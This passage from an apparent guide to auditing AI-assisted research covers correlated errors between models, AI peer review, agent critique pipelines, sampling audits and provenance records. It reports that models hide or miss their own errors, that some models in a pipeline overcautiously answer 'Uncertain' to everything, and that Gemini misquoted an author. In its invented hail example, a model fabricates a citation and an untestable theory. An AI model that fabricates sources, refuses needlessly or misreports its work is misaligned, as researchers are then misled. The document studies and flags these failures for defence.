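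*Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, September 2026) works through examples with exact solutions. In one, a particle's spin turns at a rate that depends on the spin's average direction, and the spin operators keep their usual commutation relations throughout. (Diósi thanks an AI assistant for helpful discussions.) Hsu's paper has a small example with a two-state system, but it illustrates a different formula, and the paper contains no worked example in which operators stop commuting.

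Diósi seems to be right about local theories, and a reader can check the central step in one line. He doesn't dispute Hsu's result for theories where the law at one point depends directly on conditions far away. Those theories break the rule even if distant operators commute. But the broad claim, that nonlinear evolution in general causes the conflict, fails.

Hsu doesn't seem to have published a reply to either critic, though Diósi thanks him for "a helpful correspondence". He had already warned about the risk. On his podcast Manifold, in *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, he compared the models to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague", and The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports his warning that even experts can miss the models' mistakes.

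Another AI-assisted physics result was easier to check. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer to a problem and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking the calculations by hand. The disputed step in Hsu's paper was a claim about what nonlinearity does, with no calculation to repeat. Hsu could have made that claim checkable by asking for the smallest system in which two distant operators stop commuting.

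## How to choose checkers, set the size of the audit and keep a record

Hsu used separate copies of models to check each step of his paper, and the journal's reviewers read it too, but the claim that Diósi disputes passed all of these checks. Another check helps only if the new checker is likely to notice what the earlier ones missed.

| Checker | Good at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new session | Quick, cheap screening | Tends to repeat its own mistakes |
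| A second model | Raising extra objections | Shares many errors with the first |
| A program | Numbers, quotations, identifiers | Tests only what someone coded |
| A colleague | Overstatement, missing context | May share the researcher's frame |
| An outside expert | Mistakes that are common in the literature | Has little time |

### The same model, or a program

Models are poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had frontier models solve problems in worlds with different laws of motion, then report whether they had made an error. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error, the models reported none.

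Asking a model the same question again and looking for a consistent answer helps less than it seems to. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 52% across all questions, so consistency was almost no help. Newer models do better, but *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that 17.8% to 21.5% of unanimous answers were wrong for four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

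A program is a better check on a model because the two fail in different ways. Nguyen and Bagci use code for every check that code can perform, such as whether a quotation occurs in an abstract or a p-value is below 0.05. Over five runs, the automatic checks in their paper-writing system stopped 85 errors and raised 8 false alarms. One false alarm was for a sentence stating that a result was not significant, which the program misclassified as a claim of significance.

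### Why two models make the same mistakes

Different models learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions and habits. Some articles wrongly describe the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer, and two models that learned from them could both approve that description.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but you couldn't tell which one from the vote.

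The most recent detailed measurements come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims and counted *false agreement*, which occurs when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

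$$\text{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each approve 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a researcher gives both models the same 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The first model approves 90 true claims and 20 false ones, so a claim it approves has an 82% chance of being true. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's, both models would approve 81 true claims and 4 false ones, and a claim that both approved would have a 95% chance of being true.

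Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' yes-or-no answers. At that level, both models would accept 8 false claims instead of 4. The overlap was larger when the team judged claims with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The less accurate of two classifiers accepted about 60% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted.

| The second model's errors | False claims with two approvals | Chance that a claim with two approvals is true |
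|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first model's | 4 | 95% |
| Correlated at 0.25 | 8 | 91% |
| Include 60% of the first model's | 12 | 87% |
| Identical to the first model's | 20 | 82% |

(The first three rows assume that the models reject true claims independently.)

With a 60% overlap, the second approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 4.5 for the first. Together, the two approvals provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

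Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes and two judges worth 1.4. However many similar judges someone adds, the total can't exceed 2.6.

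When all nine model judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Each judge alone was right about 68% of the time. Two independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time when they agreed, assuming that the three answers are equally common and errors split evenly. Agreement among all nine was therefore about as strong evidence as agreement between two independent judges. The models are now fairly old. "Right" meant matching the majority of 100 human annotators, so some errors may be reasonable disagreements.

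Choosing a model from a different company offers limited protection against false agreement. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between Gorbett and colleagues' classifiers from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A researcher should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

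A vote among models cannot recover a correct answer that none of them gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

An inexpensive test can expose some of the errors that models share, without an answer key. The researcher gives each model a claim and its opposite in separate sessions, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one, and two models that accept both share an error. Gorbett and colleagues found that this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' false agreements, depending on the dataset, after correcting for a tendency to say yes. The test can't detect errors when models confidently accept the false statement and reject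 the true one.

### What a second model is good for

A second model is more useful for finding errors than for approving claims. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, the most of any system, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

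The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had disclosed all their measures and exclusions. Omissions leave nothing on the page that looks wrong, so a person with a checklist of what a paper should contain may be better at finding them.

GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper. The commercial tool Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper and found 57 errors, but it caught more of the errors that the best model had missed than any other system did. The reader's time probably matters more than the price. With its extra reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Checking those comments at five minutes each would take almost six hours per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were correct, and the original papers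 had problems of their own.

Some objections are false. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects scientists' comments on AI reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. In one case, Gemini 3.0 misquoted the author and then called the author's claim incorrect. So a researcher should check any quotation in an objection before changing the draft.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In each of three runs, Nguyen and Bagci's claim auditor flagged all six exaggerated claims they had planted. But it missed some of the exaggerations that people later found in finished papers, and it flagged 24 of the 173 sentences those people had accepted.

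### *Propose, Critique, Falsify*

Developers often try to improve checking by having several agents criticise a claim in turn. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested whether such a pipeline lowers the *false discovery rate*, the share of accepted claims that are false. It used five models and three kinds of task: verifying biomedical claims, judging synthetic statistical experiments and assessing whether ideas were new.

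The pipeline made some models much too cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often answered "Uncertain" instead of judging a claim true or false, so they failed to accept many true claims. In many conditions, the false discovery rate was undefined because there were no accepted claims to divide by. A checker that answers "Uncertain" to everything never accepts a false claim, but it doesn't help the researcher.

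GPT-5.4, by contrast, accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. When a checker accepts almost everything, this rate is close to the share of false claims it received. This suggests that about three-quarters of the claims were false and GPT-5.4 rejected hardly any of them.

The paper attributes the difference to biases in the individual models that pipeline design alone can't fix. That fits the earlier evidence that the threshold for saying yes depends on both the model and the prompt. An instruction to look for flaws may make one model hesitate to accept a claim, while another may treat the claim as sound once someone has replied to the criticism.

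Every model tested had a higher false discovery rate when it repeatedly refined its own work. A likely reason is that refinement adds no evidence. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes how agents that criticise their own output often accept a flawed premise instead of exposing it. Each revision can then remove the awkward wording and obvious gaps that might have led a checker to reject a false claim.

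Anyone who builds such a pipeline should first test it on settled claims, such as the 50 about storms, and count the false claims it accepts, the true ones it rejects and the ones it marks as uncertain. A low false discovery rate means little without the other two counts.

### How well people catch errors

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. The survey couldn't show how carefully they checked or what they missed.

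Experts miss many errors when they read a whole paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that when more than 400 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, read each of three papers, they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors planted in each. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports a separate comparison in which trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a manuscript and untrained reviewers spent 109. Training had no measurable effect on the quality of reviews.

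These figures suggest that "please look over this draft" is a poor request. A colleague will probably find more errors if the researcher hands over one claim, the source and a specific question. The figures don't mean that people are worse checkers than GPT-5.5, because the papers and errors were different.

Seeing the model's answer first can make a person less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The system was simulated, and 12 of its suggestions were wrong.

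| Radiologists' experience | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built the radiologists' trust. A researcher who has just confirmed ten good citations is in a similar position. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations don't reliably prevent this. A checker should therefore write down a verdict before seeing the model's.

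### How many claims to check

Someone should check every claim that the conclusion depends on. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on ten claims has a 40% chance of relying on at least one false claim. The researcher can find these claims by asking, for each claim on the list, whether the conclusion would change if that claim were false.

A random sample is enough for the rest. If a share $e$ of the claims is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen claims contain no errors is about $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

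$$(1-e)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad e\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 60 sampled claims are all correct, the researcher can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. That still allows for up to 20 errors among 400 other claims.

The formula assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only 70% of them, finding no errors in 60 claims is still consistent with an error rate of up to 7%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but if all 60 numbers come from the same script, one bug could make them all wrong. The sample should therefore cover different scripts and sources.

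The researcher can number the claims and use a random number generator to choose which ones to check. Picking whatever looks suspicious helps to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. The sample should also include claims that two models have both accepted, because between 8% and 37% of such claims were false on three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets.

If one of the 60 claims is wrong, the upper limit rises to about 8%. It is more useful, though, to find out why the claim was wrong and then check every other claim with the same origin. If a figure came from the wrong column, for example, every figure from that column needs rechecking.

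### Where to spend the time

Checkers should spend their time where it is likely to prevent the most harm. One simple way to score a claim is to multiply the chance that it is wrong by the harm the error would do, then divide by the time the check takes. The figures below are invented, and a harm of 1 means that a short correction would fix the error.

| Kind of claim | Number | Chance each is wrong | Cost of an error | Minutes per check | Cost avoided per hour |
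|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine numbers | 60 | 2% | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Background citations | 20 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Numbers in the abstract | 2 | 2% | 20 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Main interpretations | 3 | 40% | 20 | 60 | 8 |

The routine numbers contain 1.2 expected errors in total, and so do the main interpretations. But an hour spent checking the interpretations prevents about 13 times as much harm as an hour spent checking the numbers, even though each interpretation takes 30 times as long to check. The researcher would start with the interpretations, then check the abstract and sample the rest.

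Measured error rates can replace some of these guesses. In Nguyen and Bagci's hand audit, a claim sentence was about 17 times as likely as a number to contain an error, though that ratio comes from only six errors. Researchers' records will eventually give better rates for their own model and field.

### What a provenance record contains

A *provenance record* links each claim to the source, code or person it came from and to the check it passed. Later readers can see what someone checked, so they don't have to start again. A log of everything an agent did isn't enough, because it can show that the agent opened a paper without showing which claims rely on that paper.

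In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed a detailed format for research agents. It has three kinds of entry:

- *Source*: an identifier, a DOI or web address, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- *Reasoning step*: what the model inferred, which model it was, and whether the step was a deduction, an induction or a synthesis of several sources.
- *Claim*: the statement and where it appears in the report.

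Each link between entries has a label showing whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for the other. A "supports" link also has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence implies the claim.

The "contradicts" link matters because a summary can easily obscure a conflict between studies. If one hail study finds larger stones on dusty days and another finds smaller ones, the record keeps both and links each to the claim. Rasheed and colleagues also want the record to show how the agent resolved the conflict.

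They propose four measures of a good record. *Coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to their sources. *Soundness* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. *Audit effort* is the number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. Contradiction transparency will be hard to measure because someone has to find the conflicts that the system left out.

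Rasheed and colleagues demonstrate the approach on one constructed example with four sources and three claims, although they describe this as a demonstration "at scale". Adding explicit reasoning steps raises the example's scores from 0.33 to 1 for coverage, from 0.25 to 1 for soundness and from 0 to 1 for contradiction transparency. They didn't test whether the format helps readers find errors or saves them time. Even with perfect scores, the claims could be false because the sources could be wrong.

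*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) offers a little evidence about what readers want. Eight people rated passages that a system had selected to support a model's answers, and they thought the passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. One participant complained that another method's passages looked like search results and said that provenance "should explain why this answer".

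One researcher can keep the useful parts of all this in a spreadsheet with a row for each claim:

1. The claim, with any missing context restored.
2. Who supplied it.
3. The evidence, down to the passage, or the file, run and measure. This guards against the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.
4. Whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim.
5. Who or what checked it, how and when.
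6. The verdict.

The verdicts need definitions. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses "uncertain" only when relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle the question. Its "refute" covers both contrary evidence and a substantial lack of evidence. A researcher should probably record the two kinds of "refute" separately, because a claim with no evidence may still be true.

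### The completed record for the hail exchange

The record below covers the researcher's hypothesis and the model's five sentences about Saharan dust and hail. The exchange and these results are invented, except that Carlson and Ludlam's article exists and its subject is the one recorded here.

The researcher reran the model's code and found that it had dropped 12 of the 180 days because they had no dust reading. The two averages were correct for the other 168. The model had tried 12 cutoffs for a "dusty" day. When the researcher allowed for that search, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7 mm about 3% of the time. But dust and large hail were both more common in summer. When the researcher compared days within the same month, the average gap was 2 mm, and 31% of random shuffles within months gave a gap at least that large.

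| Claim | Supplied by | Evidence | Check | Verdict | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saharan dust makes hailstones larger [over England] | Researcher | Supports: the 7 mm gap. Contradicts, weakly: the 2 mm gap within months | Researcher, shuffled data | Uncertain | Conjecture |
| 1. Carlson and Ludlam (1968) described how warm, dry air over moist air can set up severe storms | Model | Supports: the article | Researcher, read the passage | Supported | Fact |
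| 2. Harmsworth and Delacroix (2016) showed that hail [over southern England] is larger in dusty air | Model | None | Colleague, read the contents pages of *Weather* for 2016 | The article doesn't exist | Cut |
| 3. The largest [reported] hailstones averaged 31 mm on dusty days and 24 mm on clear days | Model | Supports: the output for 168 days | Program, rerun from the original file | Supported | Fact |
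| 4. A "desert–storm axis" couples continents | Model | None possible | Researcher, found no prediction to test | Uncheckable | Cut |
| 5a. Dust grains give supercooled droplets something to freeze on | Model | Supports: a laboratory study of Saharan dust | Outside expert, read the study | Supported | Fact |
| 5b. Hailstones in dusty clouds [therefore] start forming earlier and have longer to grow | Model | None yet. Rival: more hailstones share the same water | Nobody has compared radar records | Untested | Conjecture |

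The fifth sentence needs two rows because the laboratory study supports only its first half. The within-month result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, since a small real effect could easily go undetected in 168 days of data.

The researcher can now state three things as fact. Carlson and Ludlam described how this layering of air can lead to severe storms. Saharan dust can help supercooled droplets freeze. Among the 168 days with a dust reading, the largest reported hailstones averaged 31 mm on dusty days and 24 mm on clear ones. The researcher should add, in the same sentence as the averages, that the gap shrank to 2 mm when dusty and clear days were compared within the same month.

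The claims that dust makes English hailstones larger, and that it does so by starting their growth earlier, can stay as conjectures. The paper should list the rival explanations beside them and describe the radar test that could distinguish earlier growth from competition for water.

The Harmsworth and Delacroix citation and the "desert–storm axis" are cut.
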